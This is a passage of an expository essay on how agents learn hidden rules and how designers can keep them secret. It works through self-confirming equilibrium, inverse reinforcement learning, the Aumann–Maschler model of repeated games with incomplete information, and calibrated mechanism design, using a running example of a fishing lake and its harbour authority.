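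| Game | Posterior sampling, known payoffs | Posterior sampling, noisy payoffs | Direct choice, noisy payoffs | Predict then choose, noisy payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100% | 78.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 99.5% | 72.7% | 0% | 15.0% |
| Promo | 100% | 75.9% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Samaritan | 99.5% | 79.1% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Lemons | 100% | 75.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The simpler methods scored 0% in every game, even when the agents knew the payoffs. They usually settled into an equilibrium, such as mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not the cooperative one. With posterior sampling, agents that had to learn their payoffs still cooperated in roughly three quarters of the late rounds.

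This is weaker evidence about language models than it may seem, because the model did none of the learning about payoffs. Ordinary code updated the probabilities of the payoff tables, ran the simulations and selected the actions. This code was part of the *harness*, the software around a language model that gives it memory, tools and a loop for acting. The code also started with a list certain to contain the true payoffs, while an agent facing a real hidden rule has no such guarantee.

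The size of the noise affects how fast such an agent can learn. For two candidate payoffs that differ by Δ, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is Δ²/(2σ²). The nearest wrong values on Kang's lists were half a standard deviation from the truth, so a hundredfold shift in the odds takes about 37 observations of the same pair of actions. For a difference of two standard deviations, three observations are enough. Two hundred rounds are therefore plenty for learning the payoffs of actions that the agents take all the time, but perhaps not for those they rarely try.

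Kang limits the conclusion accordingly. The agents need to learn only the payoffs that arise in play and affect their decisions, and they may never recover the full table. For example, two players who always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma don't find out what mutual defection would pay. On the lake, an agent choosing between 10 and 12 tons needs to know only whether 12 tons brings a fine. If it doesn't, the agent can take the extra two tons every month without learning whether the limit is 12 tons or 19, so the designer can lose the lake while most of the rule is still secret.

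## What outcomes cannot reveal

Some parts of a rule leave no evidence, however long the game lasts, because no agent ever triggers them. Suppose the harbour authority's secret rule has another clause, which revokes the licence of any boat that lands more than 20 tons in a month. If no boat ever lands more than 15 tons, every month looks the same with or without this clause, so the agents' odds between the two versions of the rule never change. A rule is *identifiable* if agents can use the available observations to distinguish it from every rival rule, so this rule is not identifiable.

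The licence clause can't deter anyone who has never heard of it. Penalties affect the agents' catches only through what the agents believe about them, so a false belief can protect the lake as well as a true one.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Suppose all five agents are convinced that a catch above 10 tons would cost them their licence, when the limit is 12 tons and the penalty is a fine. They each land 10 tons and keep their licences, as they expected. Levine and Fudenberg (1993) named this kind of situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, each player does the best it can given its beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens along the path of play but may be wrong about what would happen elsewhere. The agents could fish this way for decades without seeing anything that contradicts their beliefs.

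An agent that believes the limit is 15 tons, however, will land 15 and soon pay a fine. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) point out this asymmetry in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*. A mistaken belief produces evidence against itself when it leads people to try something, but not when it keeps them from trying. Secrecy therefore lasts longer when agents start out too fearful than too bold.

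Curious agents may test whether their fears are true. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, ask which false beliefs survive among rational people who are patient enough to experiment. Their example is a law of Hammurabi, under which an accused man leapt into the river. If he drowned, his accuser got his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. The law discourages false accusations only if people believe that the river tends to drown the guilty and spare the innocent. A simpler superstition, that lightning strikes criminals, would not last, because young people would commit a few crimes, notice that no lightning came, and keep committing them.

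The belief about the river is harder to test because someone has to make a false accusation, which they can do only after a crime, and crimes are rare if the law works. As *Superstition and Rational Learning* explains, accusers so seldom get to use what they learn that even a patient one won't risk a false accusation. The secret catch limit is like the belief about lightning, because any owner can test it in any month by landing an extra ton. A hidden penalty for falsely reporting a neighbour would be more like the belief about the river, since owners could test it only when somebody seemed to be overfishing.

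Experiments can also mislead people who change only one thing at a time. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, two countries offer monopolies to attract a foreign investor. If only one country refuses to offer a monopoly, the investor puts all its money into the other, so refusing looks disastrous. If both refused, the investor would still invest in both and welfare per country would rise from a little over 3 to 4, but the countries can learn this only by refusing together.

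Laboratory evidence suggests that people lose money by not knowing what their other options would have brought. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Fudenberg and Levine report that responders lost money by knowingly rejecting offers, but proposers lost three to five times as much because they didn't know how responders would react to other offers. However, subjects typically play only about ten rounds, and it takes several to estimate how often people reject a given offer. Firms that set prices every day get far more feedback, so the authors doubt that such mistakes explain why firms leave prices unchanged.

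### Rational agents that stop too early

Even an agent that experiments may stop experimenting while it is still wrong. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, compared a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product to a gambler facing two slot machines with unknown odds. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, he showed that a seller with a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand, even when experimenting optimally.

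The same can happen on the lake. Suppose a small-boat owner has an eight-month season and each month can land either 10 tons, which never brings a fine, or 12 tons, which earns $1,000 more. If 12 tons is over the limit, it brings a $4,000 fine half the time, so landing it loses an average of $1,000 a month. If it is legal, faulty scales still lead to a fine one month in ten, and landing it gains an average of $600. The owner considers both cases equally likely. Trying 12 tons in the first month is worthwhile because a good result could lead to seven more months of bigger catches.

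If the first month brings a fine, the chance that 12 tons is legal falls from one half to one sixth, because fines are five times as likely when 12 tons is over the limit. Even if another trial would show for certain whether 12 tons is legal, the owner would have a one-in-six chance of gaining $600 in each of the seven remaining months and a five-in-six chance of losing $1,000 once, for an average loss of $133. Real trials are less informative, so the owner should go back to 10 tons. If 12 tons was legal all along, one owner in ten will make this mistake after the first month and won't discover it from later catches.

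A longer season gives the owner more reason to try again, but the problem may remain. Francetich and Kreps (2023) note in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* that when an agent chooses between independent options and values future rewards less than present ones, there is always some chance that it will settle on the worse option, even if it chooses optimally.

An agent that is too pessimistic about an option may never try it, and so never learn its value. Fudenberg and Levine simulated an agent that could stay with a familiar option worth 0 or try a new one that paid either +1 or −1. In one case, the new option was worth 0.2 on average but the agent expected −0.2. An agent that valued each period half as much as the one before never tried it. A more patient agent, which valued each period 90% as much as the one before, used it in about half of all periods, weighted by their importance to the agent.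 But when the new option was worth 0.5 on average and the agent expected −0.5, even the more patient agent never tried it.

Sometimes the action that looks best to an agent has the same chance of each outcome under two different rules, so its results can't reveal which rule is true. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller knows that the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1. Suppose the seller thinks the second formula is twice as likely as the first. The weighted average is then 1 − 0.5p, and a price of 1 maximizes expected revenue from the next customer. A sale or a refusal at that price gives no evidence about which formula is right, so the seller charges 1 forever. The best price is 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so the seller loses 8% or 6% of the maximum expected revenue, respectively.

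A seller can escape this trap by avoiding prices at which the two formulas give nearly the same answer. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller who does this finds the right formula exponentially fast. So a designer can't rely on such traps if agents are willing to give up a little profit to learn.

### Working out what the designer wants

Agents may not need to trigger a hidden clause if they can predict what the designer would do. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, study players who use information about one another's payoffs to predict one another's actions. For example, someone who knew the foreign investor's profits could deduce that it would still invest if both countries refused it a monopoly. Boat owners can't see the harbour authority's goal, though they can watch its decisions. If they knew the goal, they might similarly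 predict how the authority would react to a catch of 25 tons.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the *reward*, a number for each thing that can happen, is known. The task is to find the *policy*, or choice of action in each situation, that collects the most reward over time. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 sets how much a later reward counts compared with the same reward now. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the task is to infer the reward from a policy observed as behaviour.

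Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards that would make an observed policy optimal. One is always a reward of zero everywhere, since it makes every decision equally good, including the ones the authority made. Another is a reward that the authority receives for doing what it did. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain that Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. That gives a usable answer, but the observations don't show that it is the true reward.

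Even rewards that look quite sensible can be impossible to tell apart. Ng and two co-authors had proved in 1999 that *potential-based shaping* never changes which policies are best:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

R is the reward for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′, and the potential Φ can assign any number to each state. Over a sequence of steps, the potential added on reaching a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, so the total reward for every plan from that state changes by the same amount.

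Consider a neighbouring lake where the fish grow more slowly. Each month the authority either opens it to fishing or closes it. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 20 for a full lake, 10 for a half-full one and 0 for an empty one, these two rewards are related by the formula:

| Lake this month | Decision | Lake next month | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Open | Half-full | 11 | 0 |
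| Full | Close | Full | 0 | −2 |
| Half-full | Open | Empty | 4 | −6 |
| Half-full | Close | Full | 0 | 8 |
| Empty | Open | Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | Close | Half-full | 0 | 9 |

Reward A is the value of the catch. Reward B looks like the goal of a conservationist, who is pleased when stocks recover and dislikes fishing in a half-full lake. But the best policy under both rewards is to open the lake only when it is full, so owners who watch the authority follow this policy for a century will not learn which reward it has.

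### How varied situations narrow the possibilities

Cao and colleagues worked out how much about the reward a policy leaves undetermined. They assume that the observed decision-maker usually picks the better action but sometimes picks another, and that an observer eventually learns how often it picks each one. On the neighbouring lake, the reward consists of six numbers, one for each combination of state and decision. The observer learns only how often the authority opens the lake in each of the three states, so three of the reward's six numbers remain free. In general, whatever long-term value the observer assigns to each state, exactly one reward will fit the observed policy.

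Each decision reflects both the immediate reward and the value of what comes later. Cao and colleagues prove that observing decisions based on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can separate these influences and determine the reward up to an added constant. Suppose a new head of the authority values next month only 30% as much as this month. If the reward is the catch, the new head will open a half-full lake, because 4 now is worth more than 11 next month, which counts for only 3.3. If the reward is B, the new head will keep it closed. One decision by the new head can therefore distinguish the two rewards, which a century of observations under the old head could not do.

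This requires the observer to know both discount factors and to be sure that the reward hasn't changed, but a real new head might well bring new goals too.

Observers can learn much faster if they choose the situations themselves. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a software agent acts for a person in a series of tasks. The person has lasting goals that the agent doesn't know, such as courtesy to other drivers, and each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking successfully. No single task can reveal the lasting goals. But if the agent can design the tasks, it can let the person either stay in a state or move to a neutral one, and add a known bonus or penalty for staying. The person's choice then shows whether their own reward for that state is above or below a certain value. Each task halves the range of possible rewards for all the states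 at once, so ten tasks can locate rewards between −1 and 1 to within about a thousandth.

Boat owners could similarly offer the authority a fee to open a closed lake. If it refuses $4,000 and accepts $8,000, keeping the lake closed is worth between $4,000 and $8,000 to the authority. If the owners have to wait for situations to arise, they may never identify the goal exactly. Amin and colleagues show that the agent still makes a limited number of serious mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. The limit grows roughly with the square of the number of unknown reward values.

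What stays unknown also depends on the kind of evidence. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) calculated what would stay ambiguous even with unlimited data. Rewards for impossible events always stay unknown, and the table shows what else does.

| What the observer sees | What else stays ambiguous |
|---|---|
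| The exact total reward of every possible course of events | Shaping, if the starting states have a potential of zero |
| How often an imperfect decision-maker picks each action in each state | Any shaping, and how a reward is divided among the possible next states |
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that leaves the best actions the same |
| Only what a perfect decision-maker does in the states it visits | The same, plus almost everything about the states it doesn't visit |
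| How often a fallible judge prefers one short stretch of events to another | Nothing |

The fourth row describes the owners' problem with hidden clauses. If the neighbouring lake starts full and the authority follows its best policy, the lake never becomes empty. So the owners can infer almost nothing about how much the authority values an empty lake, except that it doesn't value one enough to empty the lake on purpose.

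The last row depends on the judge making fewer mistakes when the gap between the options is larger. The error rate then reveals how large each gap is, while the choices of a judge who never errs reveal only which option is better. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) has a similar result for games in which one player commits to a strategy and another responds. Learning the responder's goals can be intractable if the responder is perfectly rational, but the paper gives an efficient method for one that isn't. Errors in a designer's own decisions can therefore make its goals easier to find, even though random errors in enforcement make a catch limit harder to find.

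### When several agents are involved

*Inverse game theory* extends the problem to several decision-makers whose choices affect one another. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) defines the task as finding payoffs under which the observed play would be a Nash equilibrium. Giving every player a payoff of zero always works here too. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2015) studied how to learn utilities in games with a compact description. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) concerns the whole set of payoffs that could explain the play rather than just one.

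The conclusion also depends on what the observer assumes about the players' reasoning. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) treats each player's utility as a weighted sum of known features, and looks for weights that make the observed actions fit a chosen kind of equilibrium. Suppose an outsider sees every boat on the original lake land 10 tons each month. If the outsider assumes that the owners think only about the current month, catches above 10 tons seem to bring a penalty. But if the owners look further ahead, they may be holding back because they expect others to retaliate against overfishing, and there may be no limit.

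### Ambiguity that starts to matter

One could reply, in line with Kang's result, that this ambiguity protects very little, since agents need only the part of a rule that affects their decisions. Owners who know that the neighbouring lake opens only when full can plan their season equally well under reward A or reward B. More generally, Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in use. For most of the data sources they consider, this is true if the observer wants only the best policy for the same environment. Amin and colleagues add that if the task never changes, the agent can copy what the person did the first time.

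The reply is convincing for the parts of a rule that wouldn't change what an agent does. It doesn't apply to the owner who gave up on 12 tons after one unlucky fine, or to agents who wrongly fear for their licences at 11 tons. They would fish differently if they knew the rule, so their ignorance protects the lake. But that protection depends on fear and bad luck, and one neighbour who takes the risk and shares the results can end it.

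The reply also fails when conditions change. Suppose that closing a half-full lake refills it half the time, and that the authority's average reward for doing so is 8. The reward could be 16 if the lake refills and 0 if it doesn't, or the other way round. The authority behaves the same in both cases. If a new hatchery then makes refilling certain, closing the lake is worth 16 in the first case and 0 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on what happens next, a reward that fits perfectly in the old environment can take any values wherever the new environment works differently.

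Fudenberg and Levine illustrate a similar danger with a ruler who taxes peasants. A peasant can eat the seed corn, which is worth 1, or plant it and harvest 4. The ruler takes 1 in peacetime and all 4 in wartime, and war is as likely as peace. Planting leaves the peasant with 1.5 on average, so the peasant plants. An adviser studies the records, finds that high taxes bring in 4 and low taxes bring in 1, and recommends high taxes every year. The peasant then eats the seed, and revenue falls to zero. The adviser's figures were accurate, but they came from years when the peasant still had an even chance of low taxes.

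On the lake, the licence clause may start to matter when a small-boat owner buys a bigger boat. From years of catches up to 15 tons, the owner has learned that the limit is 12 tons and that exceeding it costs at most $4,000. Landing 25 tons instead of 12 brings in an extra $6,500, so it looks profitable even if a fine is certain. The owner lands 25 tons and loses the licence. The authority had kept the clause secret until then, so the clause did nothing to prevent the catch.

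## Using a secret gives it away: the Aumann and Maschler model

The licence clause stayed secret because the authority never had a reason to apply it. A secret is harder to keep when the authority acts on it every month, because boat owners can watch what the authority does. In the 1960s, game theorists studying arms control worked out what such a secret is worth.

In 1964, a Princeton consulting firm called Mathematica began a project on the Geneva disarmament talks for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Robert Aumann, who worked on it with Michael Maschler, describes its origins in *An interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart, 2006). The two sides met repeatedly, and neither knew how many weapons the other held. The Soviet negotiators might therefore learn something about the American arsenal from an American proposal and use it in later rounds. Aumann, Maschler and later Richard Stearns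 developed a theory of such situations in reports written between 1966 and 1968. Enthusiasts passed around bootleg copies until MIT Press published the reports as a book in 1995. Aumann summarizes the main insight as "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it".

### A closed bay and one inspector

The basic model is a repeated *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance picks one of two payoff tables at the start, and the same table applies in every round. Only one player learns which table it is. The other knows how likely each table was and sees all past actions, but not the payoffs.

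Suppose the harbour authority has closed one of the lake's two bays, each equally likely, and hasn't told a boat owner which one. Each month the authority sends its only inspector to one bay, and the owner chooses a bay to fish in. If they meet in the closed bay, the owner owes a $1,000 fine. To fit the model, suppose also that the authority cares only about revenue from fines and sends all its bills at the end of the season. Until then, the owner sees where the inspector goes but not which meetings led to a fine.

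| | Owner fishes north | Owner fishes south |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector goes north | $1,000 if the north bay is closed, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Inspector goes south | 0 | $1,000 if the south bay is closed, otherwise 0 |

The payoff table, in thousands of dollars, is [[1, 0], [0, 0]] if the north bay is closed and [[0, 0], [0, 1]] if the south bay is closed. Renault (2018) works through this standard example in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*.

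If the game lasts a single month, the inspector should go to the closed bay. The owner has an even chance of being there, so the authority earns $500 on average. But if the game continues, the owner sees where the inspector went and fishes in the other bay from then on. The authority earns nothing after the first month, so it averages only $42 a month over a twelve-month season.

The alternative is *non-revealing* play, in which the inspector behaves the same way whichever bay is closed. If the inspector tosses a coin every month, the owner learns nothing by watching. The two meet in the closed bay one month in four, so the authority earns an average of $250 a month, and in the long run it can't do better. In a twelve-month season it can raise that average to at least $271 by sending the inspector to the closed bay in the last month, when the owner has no time left to react.

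This secret keeps some value over time. If everyone knew which bay was closed, the owner would avoid it and the authority would earn nothing. The authority can keep earning $250 a month from the owner's ignorance, but only if it sends out its inspector as though it didn't know which bay was closed either. A tax office that audits exactly the returns that meet its secret trigger is acting on what it knows, so anyone who can see which returns it audits can start to work out the trigger.

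### When using the secret costs nothing

Now suppose the secret concerns a reward. The authority has marked one bay, and it owes the owner $1,000 whenever the inspector meets the owner there. The payoff tables are the same as before, but with −1 in place of 1. If the inspector tosses a coin, the authority loses $250 a month. It does better by sending the inspector to the unmarked bay every month. The owner soon realizes which bay carries the reward, but can't collect it because the inspector is never there. The authority loses nothing, so it should use its information fully.

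To find the best policy in general, let p be the probability that the owner assigns to the first table, in which the north bay is the closed or marked one. Let u(p) be the value per round of the game in which the informed player ignores the information. Both players then act as if they faced the average of the two tables, weighted by p and 1 − p. For the fines, this average is [[p, 0], [0, 1 − p]]. The inspector does best by going north with probability 1 − p, which makes the expected fine the same in both bays, so u(p) = p(1 − p). For the rewards, u(p) = −p(1 − p).

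Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the game is Cav u(p), the *concave hull* of u. This is the lowest curve that lies on or above u everywhere and has no dips. It has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the graph of u for beliefs from 0 to 1. For the fines, the graph is a dome, so the string lies on it everywhere, and its height at p = 1/2 is 1/4. For the rewards, the graph is a bowl, so the string runs straight across at a height of 0.

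The long-run value is Cav u(p) because each side can secure it, to within any margin, however small, if the game is long enough. The informed player can earn an average of at least that amount, and the uninformed player can prevent it from earning more.

### Telling the owner part of the truth

Sometimes the informed player does best by revealing only part of the secret. Suppose the owner can fish in the north bay, the south bay or the channel between them. Fishing in the closed bay now costs $4,000 wherever the inspector is, and fishing in the open bay costs nothing. In the channel, the owner pays $2,000 if the inspector is on the side of the closed bay and receives $2,000 otherwise. In thousands of dollars, the payoff tables are [[4, 0, 2], [4, 0, −2]] if the north bay is closed and [[0, 4, −2], [0, 4, 2]] if the south bay is.

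If the inspector always goes to the closed side, the owner learns which bay is open and fishes there for free. If the inspector tosses a coin every month, the owner fishes in the channel, where the payments cancel out on average. The authority therefore earns nothing in the long run, whether the inspector's choices fully reveal the secret or hide it completely.

But suppose the authority draws lots once, at the start of the season, and sends the inspector to the closed side with probability 3/4 and otherwise to the open side, to stay there all season. An owner who sees the inspector in the north concludes that there is a 3/4 chance the north bay is closed. Fishing there would cost $3,000 a month on average, while the south bay and the channel would each cost $1,000. The south bay is still risky because the inspector is sometimes on the open side, but the inspector is on the closed side often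 enough to keep the channel expensive. The authority earns $1,000 a month, even though the inspector is on the wrong side in a quarter of seasons.

The graph of u for this game looks like an M. It is 0 at p = 0, 1/2 and 1, and rises to 1 at p = 1/4 and 3/4. The string runs straight between the peaks, so its height at p = 1/2 is 1. The informed player should stay silent wherever the string touches the graph. If the string is above the graph, the informed player should reveal just enough to move the other player's belief to the nearest touching point on one side or the other. In the reward game those points are 0 and 1, so the informed player should reveal everything.

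The informed player can produce any set of beliefs whose weighted average equals the prior, a result Renault calls the *splitting lemma*. To produce the belief pₛ with overall probability λₛ, the informed player gives signal s with probability λₛpₛ/p if the first table applies, and λₛ(1 − pₛ)/(1 − p) if the second does. In the example, each signal has an overall probability of 1/2, and for the belief 3/4 the formula gives the chances of 3/4 and 1/4 used above. The authority can't make the owner more suspicious of the north bay on average, because if one signal raises the suspicion, another must lower it.

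This result also holds for many other long-run goals. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, consider players who care, for example, about how much their income fluctuates as well as its average. They prove that the most the informed player can guarantee is still Cav u(p), and that this player needs to reveal information only once, at the start. However, the uninformed player may no longer have a single strategy that holds the informed player to that amount.

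### How slowly the advantage fades

In a game of limited length, the authority can earn more than Cav u(p) by using its information a little at a time. Renault's proof bounds this extra gain by how far the owner's beliefs move. Suppose the owner updates those beliefs correctly and each month plays the best strategy for the average table at the current belief. If the inspector's behaviour that month doesn't depend on which bay is closed, the authority can expect no more than u at that belief. If the behaviour does depend on the closed bay, the authority may earn more than u, but the excess is at most the largest payoff in the tables times the expected change in the owner's beliefs.

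Those beliefs can move only so much. A correct belief is as high today, on average, as it will be tomorrow, and it always stays between 0 and 1. It follows that the expected squares of its changes add up to at most p(1 − p), which is 1/4 for a prior of 1/2. Many small changes make the most of this limit. If T months use it up equally, each squared change is 1/(4T), so each change is 1/(2√T), and together they come to √T/2. The belief about the other table moves just as much, which brings the total to √T. If M is the largest payoff, ignoring signs, then the value per round of a T-round game with two tables satisfies:

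v_T(p) ≤ Cav u(p) + 2M√(p(1 − p)) / √T

In the game with fines, the authority can therefore earn at most $10,000 extra over 100 months, or $100 a month on top of the $250. Over 10,000 months, it can earn at most $10 a month extra.

Some games reach this growth rate, but others fall well short. *On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values* (Sandomirskiy, 2015) discusses an example by Shmuel Zamir with the tables [[3, −1], [−3, 1]] and [[2, −2], [−2, 2]]. Without information, this game is worth 0 at every belief, so any gain comes from the secret. The total gain grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. The same happens if prices can change by any amount when an insider who knows an asset's true value trades with someone who doesn't. The insider can profit from tiny price changes that reveal little. If prices can change only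 in fixed steps, every profitable change reveals a lot, and the insider's total profit stays below a fixed limit however long the trading lasts.

The calculation of beliefs assumes that the owner knows how the authority decides where to send its inspector. If the owner guesses this wrong, the authority could mislead the owner by bluffing. Sorin explains in *Reviews and Comments* that Aumann and Maschler solved this problem with a method developed by the mathematician David Blackwell. In the game with fines, the owner can keep two tallies, one of the fines due if the north bay is closed and one of the fines due if the south bay is closed. By choosing bays to keep both tallies down, the owner can bring the long-run average of each to $250 a month or less without ever learning which bay is closed.

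### How well people keep such secrets

Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information*, tested the theory in the laboratory with three games. The informed player should reveal the whole secret in one, none of it in another and part of it in the third. Each game lasted between one and five rounds, and people played it 20 times to gain experience. The game in which the player should reveal nothing was the closed-bay game with payoffs multiplied by ten. Over five rounds, a player who used the information every time would average 1 point per round against a good opponent, while one who ignored it would average 2.5.

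People used their information very accurately when they should have, but they couldn't ignore it completely when that was the better policy. They did reveal less when revealing would reduce their earnings more. Informed players' average earnings fell as the games got longer and stayed above the long-run value, as the theory predicts. *Using or Hiding Private Information* is slightly more cautious in the abstract of its journal version, which says the value of information didn't always match the prediction. Five rounds are too few to show whether people would learn to hide their information in a long game, but the results suggest that people with useful information tend to reveal it too soon.

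### How shared rules differ from the model

Real situations rarely meet all the model's assumptions. In the model, the owner knows from the start that exactly one of two bays is closed and how likely each is to be the closed one. People who face a secret credit score or audit trigger usually don't have a list of the possible rules. The model also assumes that the owner makes perfect inferences. The authority can secure $250 a month even against an ideal opponent, and it could earn more from an owner who didn't notice where the inspector went.

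Whether the authority should use its secret also depends on its patience. If it cares only about this month, it should use the secret at once and take the $500. More generally, sending the inspector to the closed bay every month beats tossing a coin forever if the authority values each month less than half as much as the one before. An official who will soon leave office may therefore give away a secret that a successor would have wanted to keep. The tables never change in this model, and games whose hidden state changes over time need a separate theory.

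Most designers don't only want to take as much as possible from the agents. If the authority closed a bay to let fish spawn there, the owners might benefit from knowing which bay it was. Aumann told Hart that players whose interests overlap may want to reveal information, and Hart pointed out that they then need a way to make the other side trust them. Sorin adds that cooperation can fail for lack of trust even when it would benefit both players. Whether a designer can commit to a mechanism in advance can also matter in such games, though it makes no difference in a zero-sum game.

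Agents usually have secrets of their own, such as how much a fine would hurt them. When both sides have private information, the game may have no single long-run value. In an example that Renault takes from Mertens and Zamir, one player can guarantee a payoff of only −1/4, while the other can't guarantee keeping that payoff below 0.

A designer also tends to face many agents, who can watch how it treats the others. Pahl (2023), in *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games*, studies an informed player with two opponents who see each other's games. In Pahl's example, the United States is negotiating with Russia and Iran, and may want to hide the size of its arsenal from Russia but reveal it to Iran to strengthen its bargaining position. If each country can follow both negotiations, the best policy towards one may hurt the United States in its negotiation with the other. Pahl finds that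 under some conditions the informed player can still earn as much as in two separate games, but in other cases the loss can be severe.

The assumption about what agents observe may matter most. If the owner couldn't see the inspector's movements or the fines, the authority could send the inspector to the closed bay every month and earn $500 each time without revealing anything. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (Perchet, 2018) covers such cases by defining non-revealing play as play that produces the same signals whichever table applies. With this definition, the long-run value is still the concave hull of u.

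Under most hidden rules, though, agents see more of their own results than the model allows. Suppose the authority sends each bill straight away. Even if the inspector tosses a coin, the owner learns from any meeting whether that bay is closed, because the meeting either leads to a fine or doesn't. They meet every two months on average. After the first meeting, the owner fishes only in the open bay, and the secret is worth nothing to the authority.

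## What a designer can still achieve when participants learn

In the closed-bay game, the authority wants only to take the owner's money, and the owner can't refuse to play. Most designers want something else, such as a purchase or a truthful answer, from people who can usually walk away. The economists Laura Doval and Alex Smolin study such cases in *Calibrated Mechanism Design*. A designer commits to a mechanism whose results depend on a *state*, a fact only the designer knows, such as how often users click on an advertisement. The agents know how the mechanism works in each state, but not which state they are in. Doval and Smolin ask what the designer can still achieve once the agents have used the mechanism many times and learned everything they can from the results they get.

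### A price that works only once

Suppose a seller repeatedly offers a good to a buyer who values it at either 1/2 or 1. Demand is either low or high, with equal probability, and never changes. The buyer's value is 1 with probability 1/3 if demand is low and 2/3 if it is high. The seller knows the demand, while the buyer knows only their own value.

If the two meet just once, the seller can capture the good's entire value. The seller commits to giving the good away if demand is low and charging 3/2 if it is high, and the buyer must accept or refuse before finding out which. A buyer who values the good at 1 infers a 2/3 chance that demand is high, so they expect to pay 2/3 × 3/2 = 1. A buyer who values it at 1/2 infers a 1/3 chance, so they expect to pay 1/2. Both expect to pay exactly what the good is worth to them, so both are just willing to accept. The seller earns 3/4 on average.

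This scheme earns the seller nothing from the second meeting on. If the good was free, the buyer knows it always will be and keeps taking it. If it cost 3/2, the buyer never comes back.

Posted prices do better in the long run. A single price for both states earns 1/2 on average, because a price of 1/2 always sells and a price of 1 sells half the time. The seller earns more by charging 1/2 when demand is low and 1 when it is high. The higher price sells two-thirds of the time and earns 2/3, so the average over both states is 7/12. These prices reveal demand, but the buyer still does best by buying whenever the good is worth the price.

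| Seller's policy | Average revenue at the first meeting | Average revenue at each later meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Free if demand is low, 3/2 if high, revealed after the buyer accepts | 0.75 | 0 |
| One posted price in both states | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Posted price of 1/2 if demand is low, 1 if high | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The hidden price brings in 0.75 in total, no matter how many times the two meet, so the open prices have brought in more by the second meeting. The seller still gains 1/12 per meeting from knowing the demand, but gains nothing from hiding it.

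### Mechanisms that survive learning

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if each agent does best by reporting truthfully, and *individually rational* if no agent would be better off staying out. A *calibrated mechanism* keeps both properties after the agents have learned everything they can from their own outcomes.

Outcomes can teach an agent how each report it might make changes its chances of each result. For example, when demand is high and the seller posts a price of 1, the buyer learns that claiming a value of 1/2 brings nothing and that claiming 1 brings the good at that price. An agent doesn't necessarily learn the state, because it can't use outcomes to distinguish two states in which the designer offers the same terms. But the more the terms vary with the state, the more the agents learn, and the more chances they have to exploit what they know or to leave.

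With a single agent, this condition amounts to requiring transparency, because an agent who has learned its terms from experience is in the same position as one told them at the start. Doval and Smolin note that some online marketplaces already tell sellers how likely a sale is at each price.

Their first theorem covers *private values*, where the state doesn't affect how much an agent wants each result. The seller's example fits because a buyer who values the good at 1 does so in either state, even though high demand makes that value more likely. With private values, the designer can do no better than to use the mechanism for each state that it would choose if everyone knew the state.

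Hiding the state helps a designer because the terms then have to be acceptable only on average, so a good deal in one state can make up for a bad deal in another. Once agents know their terms, each deal has to be acceptable by itself. The designer therefore has a separate problem to solve in each state, and the solution is the mechanism that would be best if the state were public. The designer still doesn't have to publish anything. If the same terms are best in two states, agents may never find out which one they are in, but telling them would not make the designer worse off.

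On a lake that the authority restocks every month, an owner who cares only about fish and fines has private values, regardless of what the authority knows about the lake. The authority kept its 12-ton limit secret and relied on owners to stop at 10 tons. In the long run, it can do no better than to set the limit it would choose if it had to publish it and expected owners to fish right up to it.

### Hiding part of the state

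Doval and Smolin's second theorem shows that, with a single agent, calibrated mechanisms achieve exactly the same results as *two-stage mechanisms*, in which the designer first discloses some information about the state and then applies a rule that ignores everything else about it. The designer can keep the rest hidden because outcomes can't reveal information the rule doesn't use.

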